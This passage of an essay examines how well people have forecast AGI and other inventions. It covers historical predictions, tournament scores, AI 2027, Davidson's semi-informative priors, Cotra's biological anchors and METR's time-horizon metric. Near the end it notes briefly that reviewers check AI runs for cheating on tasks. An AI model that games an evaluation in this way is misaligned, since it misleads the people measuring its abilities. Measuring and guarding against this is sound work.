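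Such a physicist could still have made a useful forecast by separately estimating the chance that a suitable element existed and would soon be found, and the chance that a working reactor would then follow within, say, ten years. In 1934 almost all the uncertainty was about the first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments revealed fission in December 1938, and a controlled chain reaction followed on 2 December 1942. Szilard had not predicted either date, but he knew what he was looking for, so he recognised what fission meant as soon as he heard about it.

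### The Wrights and their rivals

Wilbur Wright's case seems simpler. In the summer of 1901, the glider he and his brother Orville had built produced much less lift than they had calculated, and Wilbur said that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903.

Nobody is sure how long Wilbur Wright said it would take for people to fly. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes him as later confessing that he had said fifty years. A Mississippi State University page quotes a milder version, that flight would come but "not be within our lifetime", and adds that Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Time also gives a thousand. All of these look like recollections, and people who have succeeded at something may well exaggerate how hopeless it once seemed. The story is decent evidence that a leading expert was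 discouraged two years before he succeeded, but it is a poor record of a numerical forecast.

Wilbur was mistaken partly because, in August 1901, he was judging how far off flight was by the tools he had then. That autumn the brothers built a better tool, a small wind tunnel. They tested about 200 model wings in it and found out which shapes gave enough lift.

The *New York Times* made a much worse forecast in October 1903, when it suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*. The editorial started from a guess that a bird would take a thousand years to evolve wings if it already had rudimentary ones and ten thousand if it had none. It then assumed that engineers would be much slower than evolution. There is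 more reason to expect them to be faster, as Chalmers argues in the case of intelligence.

Knowing how to build an aeroplane did not make it easy to forecast when other people would build one. In a 1908 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright recalled that three rivals in France had predicted two years earlier that someone there would surpass the brothers within three months. He had predicted that an independent solution would take at least five years. The rivals were plainly wrong, but Wilbur's forecast is harder to judge. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909, but by then French builders had seen the Wrights' machine fly, so their solution was arguably not independent.

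### Confident forecasts that came too early

Experts who expected an invention too soon are just as easy to find. In a lecture in November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, presented four predictions he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. It took forty years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

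Simon thought he knew where to start because he and Newell had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic. They expected the same approach to extend to everything else, and it is fair to call this the first-step fallacy. But Simon's 1957 predictions were specific enough for people to see that they were wrong and, in the case of chess, by how much.

Fusion power is a harder case for premise 2, because physicists had a good idea of how it might be achieved. They knew that fusion powers the Sun, and by the mid-1950s they could calculate how hot and dense a gas had to be, and for how long, to give out more energy than it took in. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 Cockcroft, by then the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, said he was 90% certain that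 a machine called ZETA had produced fusion. It had not, and the laboratory withdrew the claim in May. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet hit with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station.

Forecasters who understand the pathway to an invention can still be wrong by decades. Fusion's forecasters understood the pathway but didn't know how long the remaining engineering would take. Premise 2 treats a pathway as what makes an estimate possible, but forecasters can't estimate the engineering time from a pathway unless people have done something similar before.

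### Why picked examples cannot give a base rate

People who think AGI is near often cite Rutherford and Wright, while people who think it is remote cite Simon and fusion. These examples don't show how often experts are wrong, because writers chose them for being memorable mistakes. Writers rarely mention accurate forecasts, such as a physicist correctly saying that something was fifty years away.

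The examples also make it easy to confuse two probabilities. The Wright story suggests that experts often still dismiss an invention when it is about to arrive, which concerns P(dismissal | arrival soon). A reader who hears an expert dismiss AGI wants to know P(arrival soon | dismissal), which can be very different. Imagine a thousand hoped-for inventions, ten of which will arrive within three years. Experts dismiss eight of those ten and 792 of the other 990. Of the 800 dismissed inventions, only eight, or 1%, are about to arrive, which is the same as the share among all thousand. A reader could therefore learn about all eight mistaken dismissals without learning whether a dismissal means that an invention is far away.

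### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues from the flight and fission cases that experts often see no way to build a thing until very shortly before somebody builds it. They say "fifty years" when they don't know how to do it, and not knowing how feels the same whether success is fifty years away or two. The first reason he lists among those that heads of AI laboratories give for thinking AGI is decades off is almost exactly the argument from an unknown starting point, that "the author does not know where to start".

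Yudkowsky's explanation is that progress depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge of a field will not see a breakthrough coming, and that experts judge difficulty by their present tools. He suggests that a student in 2017 could do in a week most of what the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The title refers to a well-known experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. People on their own usually reported it, but people sitting with actors who ignored it seldom did. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute what any sign means. The split among researchers in the Cybernews survey over whether AGI already exists is the kind of disagreement he had in mind.

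One of his historical examples is weaker than it looks. He says that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when another physicist asked what he meant, said "10 percent". The two accounts give the same number, but it shows that Fermi had not ruled out a chain reaction. If a good forecaster gives ten events a 10% chance each, about one of them should happen. Fermi's estimate may have been too low, but a single event is not enough to tell.

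A reader's comment under the essay makes a related point with a twenty-sided die. Suppose you roll it until you get a 1. The chance that the first 1 comes on roll n is

(19/20)^(n−1) × 1/20,

and the average wait is 20 rolls. After any number of failures, the expected wait is still 20 rolls, and that is also your correct estimate just before the roll that succeeds. An inventor whose breakthrough has a 2% chance of coming in any year should likewise expect to wait fifty years, right up to the year in which it comes. Being surprised at the end is therefore compatible with having forecast perfectly. Real research does give some warning, unlike a die, but the example shows that an expert who says "fifty years" and succeeds in two need not have reasoned badly.

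Yudkowsky agrees with much of premise 2. He writes that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead. To know that AGI is decades away, he says, one would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find. He uses this against people who are confident that AGI is far off, and it counts against Floridi's inference that, since we do not know how to begin, true AI will not happen.

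But it gives no support to anyone who thinks AGI is near. If experts see no path both when success is close and when it is distant, then their seeing no path is uninformative in both directions. The evidence should change a person's odds by the ratio

P(no visible path | AGI is near) / P(no visible path | AGI is far).

If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change. It is probably a little below 1, because experts can see some inventions coming. Suppose experts would see no path 80% of the time when AGI is near and 95% of the time when it is far. A 20% probability that AGI is near should then fall to about 17%. Another comment under the essay makes the same point, that absence of evidence is weak evidence of absence. Yudkowsky does not claim to know that AGI is imminent. Any estimate of how likely that is has to rest mainly on something other than experts' failure to see a path.

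He also doubts that the experts based their long-range statements on any model of progress. At a conference where a panel had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panellists for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60%. The Winograd prediction seems to have narrowly held, since the two years ended around the start of 2019 and researchers reported a score of about 90% that July.

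Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, replies that the silence proves little. Even someone with a detailed model of AI progress would need time to work out the least impressive thing that it implies is impossible, and would risk looking foolish by answering in public. He also denies that a long-range forecast must rest on a short-range one. For example, someone might expect machine learning to master many more tasks but never become general, which implies hardly anything about the next two years. One reader compares this to how climate scientists can project a trend over decades without predicting next month's weather.

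Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable to learn from a result such as a computer's victory at Go mainly that Go was easier than people had supposed, and to leave one's date for AGI almost unchanged. A reader objects that this can violate the rules of probability. If H is the claim that AGI will arrive within twenty years and E is some future breakthrough, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

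Suppose the chance of near-term AGI is 20% and the chance of a particular breakthrough is 30%. If the breakthrough would raise the chance of AGI to 34%, its failure to appear must lower it to 14%. If the breakthrough would not change the chance of AGI, neither would its failure to appear. Sceptics who discount AI's successes therefore cannot count its missed targets as evidence that AGI is far away. Likewise, enthusiasts who discount the missed targets cannot count the successes as evidence that AGI is near.

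### How accurate AI forecasts have been

A fairer test would collect forecasts before anyone knows how they will turn out, or at least include every forecast that can be found. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried the second approach in 2012. Of the 257 statements about AI in their collection, which went back to 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of these to a single year. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Old predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones.

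This suggests that many people had been choosing dates near enough to be interesting and far enough away to be safe, rather than working them out. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, a finding sceptics have often repeated. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

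The collection also cannot show that forecasters are biased towards early dates. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction in the collection was either too early or still open, and none could have proved too late.

Forecasts of smaller milestones avoid this difficulty because some of them can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities for hundreds of events and tried to change each other's minds. In 2025 the institute scored the questions whose answers were known by then. Four were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

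| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. One general surge in language models was behind all four results, so it is fairer to say that forecasters made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about one in 500.

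The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, which suggests that knowing the field helped, although people who choose to work on AI may expect more of it anyway. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that the institute could score. The same participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, using the same methods in the same months. They expected cheaper clean hydrogen, and far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air, than companies delivered.

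Experts underestimated AI again after the tournament. The institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best AI score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. The median forecast was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This is only one question, and the median does not show how much probability the experts gave to higher scores.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published this scenario in April 2025. It describes almost month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best models at that time scored about 75%. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that most of the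 qualitative ones were on schedule but that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. The team graded its own predictions, but it had published the numbers in advance, so outsiders can check them.

The tournament's forecasts for AI were too late and those in *AI 2027* were too early, so moving every date in the same direction would not have fixed them all. One would expect this pattern if forecasters have some information about the pace of AI but trust it too much, and the remedy for that is a wider distribution. According to Premise 2, even a wide distribution would be groundless. That is hard to maintain for milestones two or three years away, since *AI 2027* was off by only a third in its pace.

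There is much less evidence about forecasts of AGI itself. Nobody can yet score a forecast that gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and people who forecast well over three years may not do so over twenty. In the tournament, participants who did well on the short-range questions held much the same range of views about the risks of the coming century as those who did badly.

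## Estimating arrival without assuming a pathway

Since short-range records give little guidance about when AGI will arrive, another approach is to ignore how AI works and ask how long people usually take to reach goals of this kind. The most thorough attempt is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one report a year, stating how much research and computing power went into AI and whether anyone has built AGI yet. This person has never heard of neural networks or chess programs. Davidson asks what probability the person could reasonably assign to AGI by a given year.

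Such a probability is a prior, meaning one that a person holds before considering certain evidence, in this case everything researchers have learned about AI. The hermit has no pathway in mind, so if the hermit can still make a reasonable estimate, premise 2 is false as written.

### The rule

In the simplest version of Davidson's method, each calendar year is one trial, which either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, q, so a long run of failures gives the hermit reason to think q is small. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die would learn nothing about the chance of a 1 from a run of failures, because they already know it.

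To express this uncertainty, the hermit spreads belief over the possible values of q with a Beta distribution, Beta(1, b), whose density is

b(1 − q)^(b−1).

A larger b puts more of the belief on small values of q. The average value of q is 1/(1 + b), which is also the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Davidson calls this the first-trial probability, p, so

b = 1/p − 1.

The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − q)^n over the distribution, which works out as b/(b + n). The chance of n + m failures is likewise b/(b + n + m). Once n trials have failed, the chance that the next m will all fail too is the ratio of these, (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

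m/(b + n + m).

In this formula, b works like a number of imaginary failures. With p = 1/300, b is 299, so the hermit reasons like someone who had already watched 299 years of failure before the research began. The formula also gives a 50% chance of success within the first b trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a median wait of 299 years.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the special case p = 1/2, or b = 1. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days, and answered (N + 1)/(N + 2). His rule initially treats every value of q as equally likely. Applied to AGI in 2020, after 64 failed years, it gives a 20% chance of success by the end of 2036.

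Davidson rejects this estimate because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting each month as a trial instead of each year would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Davidson accounts for that knowledge by setting a low first-trial probability, which is why he calls his priors "semi-informative".

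His full version has one more input, which controls how fast the hermit's estimate falls as failures accumulate. The formula above assumes one imaginary success alongside the imaginary failures. If it assumed half a success instead, each real failure would count for twice as much. The change makes little difference for p = 1/300, where it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### How much the start date matters

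Suppose the hermit wants to estimate the chance of AGI arriving in the ten years from 2026 to 2035. If the effort began with the Dartmouth conference in 1956, 70 trials have failed. One could also argue that it began in 2012, when deep learning first clearly outperformed other methods at recognising images, in which case only 14 have. With m = 10, the formula gives these results.

| Start date | Failed years | p = 1/300 | p = 1/100 | p = 1/2 (Laplace) |
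|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 2012 | 14 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 40% |

Moving the start date more than triples the answer under Laplace's rule, but adds only half a percentage point with p = 1/300. The difference comes from the denominator, b + n + m. When b is 1, the denominator consists almost entirely of the years of failure and the ten years ahead, so the number of years of failure matters greatly. When b is 299, the hermit already expected a long wait, so another 56 years of failure barely changes the estimate.

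So the objection that nobody knows when the search for AGI really began is strong against Laplace's rule but weak against Davidson's. The table also shows that the failures since 1956 are weak evidence on their own. With p = 1/300, seventy years without AGI lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who reaches a much lower figure by this method must have thought, before AI research started, that AGI would take many centuries. Davidson concludes that these failures mainly count against very confident forecasts that AGI is near.

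One could set the start date much earlier, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial gives a chance of about 0.2% by 2036, almost regardless of p. But technical progress was far slower in the Bronze Age than it is now, so Davidson weights past years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones. With p = 1/300, this gives a chance of about 3% by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a start in 1956.

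But the first-trial probability should depend on the start date. Someone who starts the clock in 2012 presumably does so because deep learning made success more likely, and should then give the first year after 2012 a better chance than the first year after Dartmouth. A first-trial probability of 1/20, for example, would give a ten-year figure of 10/(19 + 14 + 10), or 23%. The method gives its highest estimates when a late start is combined with a high first-trial probability.

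### Where one chance in 300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that AGI might resemble.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
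| Transformative technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 scientific and technical achievements that took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he lowers his estimate to allow for the fields that failed. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a field a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within a century. He uses the technologies of 2020 to check that the estimate isn't too high. If about ten fields are each pursuing something transformative, a high chance of success for each would imply a technological revolution every few years, which nobody observes. For mathematics, he uses data from AI Impacts showing that an unsolved conjecture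 has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

Davidson regards all four arguments as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. When he counts calendar years from 1956, that range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036, with a central estimate of 4%.

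The obvious objection is what philosophers call the reference-class problem. AGI belongs to many reference classes, and no rule picks out the right one. Reviewers of the report suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold, which would lower the estimate. One can answer that no animal teleports, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is possible, and that large, well-funded laboratories are working on AGI. These are good reasons to give teleportation little weight, but they don't determine exactly how much.

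The problem rules out a single correct prior, but some priors are still less reasonable than others. A first-trial probability of 1/2 implies that the Dartmouth group had an even chance of succeeding within a year, and one in a million implies a median wait of a million years for something that a scientific field is actively trying to build. Across the widest range of first-trial probabilities that Davidson finds defensible, from 1/3000 to 1/50, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 0.5% to 12%, which is a wide range but excludes both near-certainty and odds of one in ten thousand.

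### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs. Doubling the total from one million researcher-years to two million then counts as much as doubling it from one thousand to two thousand.

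He sets the first-trial probability for this version so that, if AI had grown at the rate of a typical field, the new count would give the same answer as counting years. For that rate he uses the growth of American research as a whole, about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI publications grew by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. In the formula, the 64 failed years become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, twice the earlier figure. The extra failures before 2020 lower the estimate, but the extra trials expected by 2036 raise it by more.

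Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system gives a higher central estimate, 15%, because computing power has grown faster than the number of researchers. Davidson also gives half the weight in this estimate to versions that start counting trials only when developers could use as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks.

This version comes closer to assuming a pathway, since it supposes that more computing power brings AGI nearer, which Floridi and Deutsch would deny. It also depends on a forecast of spending. Davidson conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, but OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Trials of this kind have therefore come faster than that assumption implied, which means more chances of success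 but also more failures to count.

To reach an overall estimate, Davidson gives each version an initial weight and reserves some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each version predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
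| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He acknowledges that he chose the weights by intuition. The low and high columns are meant as extremes, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one several bold choices.

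A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes measuring effort by the number of people who take an interest in when AGI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially until AGI exists, half of these people live within one doubling time of its arrival, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. This argument depends on treating oneself as a random member of the group, which is the disputed step in the self-sampling assumption. By the same reasoning, members of any growing field would have concluded that success was close, even in fields that went on growing for another century.

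### Adding what is known about AI

People who know something about AI can start from the hermit's estimate and update it, multiplying the odds by how many times as likely their evidence is if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. With a start in 1956 and p = 1/300, the odds of AGI within ten years are about 1 to 37, or 2.6%. Someone who thinks the recent progress of language models is ten times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't would raise that probability to 21%. The same evidence would raise the 12% given by Laplace's rule to 58%. Raising the probability from 2.6% to 50% would take evidence that is 37 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Even someone who doesn't trust the prior's exact value can use it to see how strong the case for near-term AGI has to be.

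Davidson gives examples of evidence that points in each direction. In 2021 AI systems could not run a company or conduct scientific research, which was a reason to lower the probability for the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his, which gave anyone who trusts those surveys a reason to raise it. Forecasters must avoid using the same evidence twice. For example, someone who has counted trials by computing power has already accounted for its growth and cannot treat that growth as new evidence.

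The simplest update requires no judgement about AI. In 2021 Davidson calculated that his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had still not arrived by 2025. In the calendar-year version, nearly all of that fall comes from having 11 years left before 2036 instead of 16, rather than from the five more years of failure.

Failure can also count against a prior itself. Someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule should by 2026 be about 95% sure that AGI is impossible, because the rule gave only a 1 in 71 chance to seventy failures in a row. If the 80% had gone to the version with p = 1/300, which gave the same failures an 81% chance, the probability that AGI is impossible would have risen only from 20% to about 24%. So although Laplace's rule looks optimistic about the next ten years, anyone who seriously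 considered an alternative would have abandoned it long ago.

### Whether the prior does all the work

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the method, calls the prior "useless" and doubts that there is any clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. But the first-trial probability determines a whole distribution of waiting times, so forecasters can choose it by thinking about periods they find easier to judge than 1956, when asking how likely AGI was is certainly odd. Someone who gives a serious scientific field a 25% chance of reaching such a goal within a century has in effect chosen a first-trial probability of 1/300.

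The choice of p still largely determines the answer. With p = 1/300, the data since 1956 barely change the estimate, and doubling a small p almost doubles the chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson agrees that his results depend heavily on his inputs. The method shows what a person's opinion about the difficulty of AGI implies for the next decade, which makes it possible to spot opinions with absurd implications, but it doesn't measure the difficulty itself.

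Another objection is that researchers build on earlier work, so years of research are unlike repeated rolls of a die. AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957, but the basic model makes the first year the most likely. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several separate tasks, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of finishing them all within a century at 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring more tasks makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% has to fall in later decades. If the tasks have to be done in order, the yearly chances after about fifty years are still within a factor of two of the basic model's.

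These results depend on the hermit not knowing how many tasks remain. Suppose someone knew that three independent tasks were each unfinished after 64 years of work. Even under Laplace's rule, which gives each a 20% chance of being finished by 2036, the chance of finishing all three would be 0.8%. This is the best version of Littman's view that many breakthroughs are missing, and it can justify a very low probability. But it requires a sceptic to know which breakthroughs are missing, which is knowledge of the route. It also assumes that success at one task is no evidence about the others, so that even solving 997 problems out of a thousand would be no evidence about how hard the last three were.

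### When the clock starts for one research programme

In a 2025 online debate about how quickly a new approach to AI could lead to AGI, a sceptic thought it extremely unlikely that any approach could do so within seven years of its conception. The sceptic pointed to LeCun, who set out his plan for world models in 2022 and said in 2024 that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That is at least twelve years from the 2022 paper. The sceptic's other example was the four decades between an early form of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, and its triumph in image recognition.

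The other side replied that 2022 was the wrong starting point, because many approaches develop in obscurity for years or decades, and the one that leads to AGI may already be among them. The interval that matters to people who need to prepare runs from when an approach becomes impressive enough to notice to when it produces AGI, and this person guessed it might be two years or less. Both agreed that getting from a first obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years, and they disagreed largely about which interval to measure.

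Davidson's formula is much less sensitive to the choice of start date than Laplace's rule. If LeCun's programme began in 2022, it had gone four years without success by the end of 2025, and Laplace's rule gives it a 67% chance of producing AGI in the next ten years. If it began in 1989, when LeCun was training neural networks to read handwritten digits, the figure is 21%. A researcher could therefore make AGI look imminent under Laplace's rule by publishing a new plan and counting from that date. Davidson's formula with p = 1/300 gives 3.2% for the 2022 start and 2.9% for the 1989 start. Even these figures are probably too high for a single programme, because 1/300 is an estimate for the whole field, and LeCun's approach has to be the right one as well as succeed in time.

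Counting trials from the point when an approach becomes impressive is legitimate, but it raises the first-trial probability. By then, observers have learned that the approach works unusually well, so they should expect much more from its next year than from the first year of an untested idea. Nobody has good data on how much more. People in the debate cite the rapid progress of language models since 2018 and the slow progress of backpropagation, but they chose both cases knowing how they had turned out.

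The sceptic had also put the chance of AGI by 2032, by any approach, at significantly less than 0.1%. For the formula to give a figure that low for the next seven years after 70 years of failure, the first-trial probability must be below about 1 in 6,900. That is less than half the lowest value Davidson thinks anyone could easily justify, and it implies that a well-informed person in 1956 should have expected AGI to take some seven thousand years. The sceptic also cited weaknesses in current AI systems as evidence, in addition to the record of failure. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives about a 1.9% chance of AGI in those seven years. To lower that to 0.1%, the evidence from current systems would have to be about nineteen times as likely if AGI will not arrive by 2032 as if it will.

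## Estimating arrival along an assumed pathway

Unlike Davidson's hermit, most forecasters know something about how AI works. They often use this knowledge by assuming a route to AGI, estimating how much of it remains and dividing that by the speed of progress. They don't have to know that the route is right, because the result is only the date at which AGI would arrive if it were. A sceptic can then say which of the assumptions they reject.

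### Biological anchors

The most influential early forecast of this kind was *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that they could build it by training a very large neural network in roughly the way they already trained smaller ones, and that they mainly lacked computing power.

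Since nobody knew how much computing power that would take, Cotra based her estimates on biology. One of her "anchors" is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which comes to 10^24 operations at 10^15 per second over the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32. Another is the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, roughly 10^41 operations. Four more anchors fall between these two. One is based on the human genome as a guide to the size of the problem, and three are based on how much training a network comparable to the brain would need. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra spread 90% of her belief over the six anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are much too low.

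She then compared the computation needed with the computation that the richest developer could buy. The gap closes because budgets grow, chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computation. If C is the amount needed now, A the amount affordable now, and r the number of times the gap halves each year, the wait in years is

log2(C/A) / r.

In Cotra's central case, budgets doubled about every two years, while chips and algorithms each improved twofold about every two and a half years, so r is 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5, or 1.3. At that rate, a tenfold error in C moves the date by only 2.6 years, or by about four years once budgets can grow no faster than the economy. But the anchors span seventeen factors of ten, so the forecast still covers many decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

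In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky objects that the anchors do not constrain the method engineers will use. He notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as people could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power so differently. He thinks the same is true of computation, because the amount AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and biology does not show how good an algorithm people will find. The dialogue opens with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when computers would match his estimate of the brain's processing power. Supercomputers passed his figure by then, but human-level AI did not follow.

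Cotra's defenders replied that the anchors were meant to put an upper bound on the date rather than pinpoint it. If current training methods would work given some enormous amount of computation, AGI should arrive by the year people can afford that amount, or sooner with a better method. Yudkowsky agreed that better methods would make the true date earlier but denied that a distribution centred on 2050 was a useful bound. The bound also holds only if current training methods can produce general intelligence, which Floridi and Deutsch would deny.

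Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was right about scaling and the boom that followed, but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Cotra herself had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Her estimate of algorithmic progress now looks much too slow. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Using that figure raises r from 1.3 to 2.4, which nearly halves the wait. Cotra's assumption about the route has therefore held up better than her estimate of the speed, and the error in speed mattered more than a tenfold error in an anchor would have.

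### How METR measures a time horizon

Later forecasters replaced the biology with measurements of what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

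The suite that METR used until late 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Typical tasks are writing a particular function or training a program to sort data into classes. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, its length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead.

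The AI system then attempts each task several times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t).

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). For an 80% success rate, the left-hand side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

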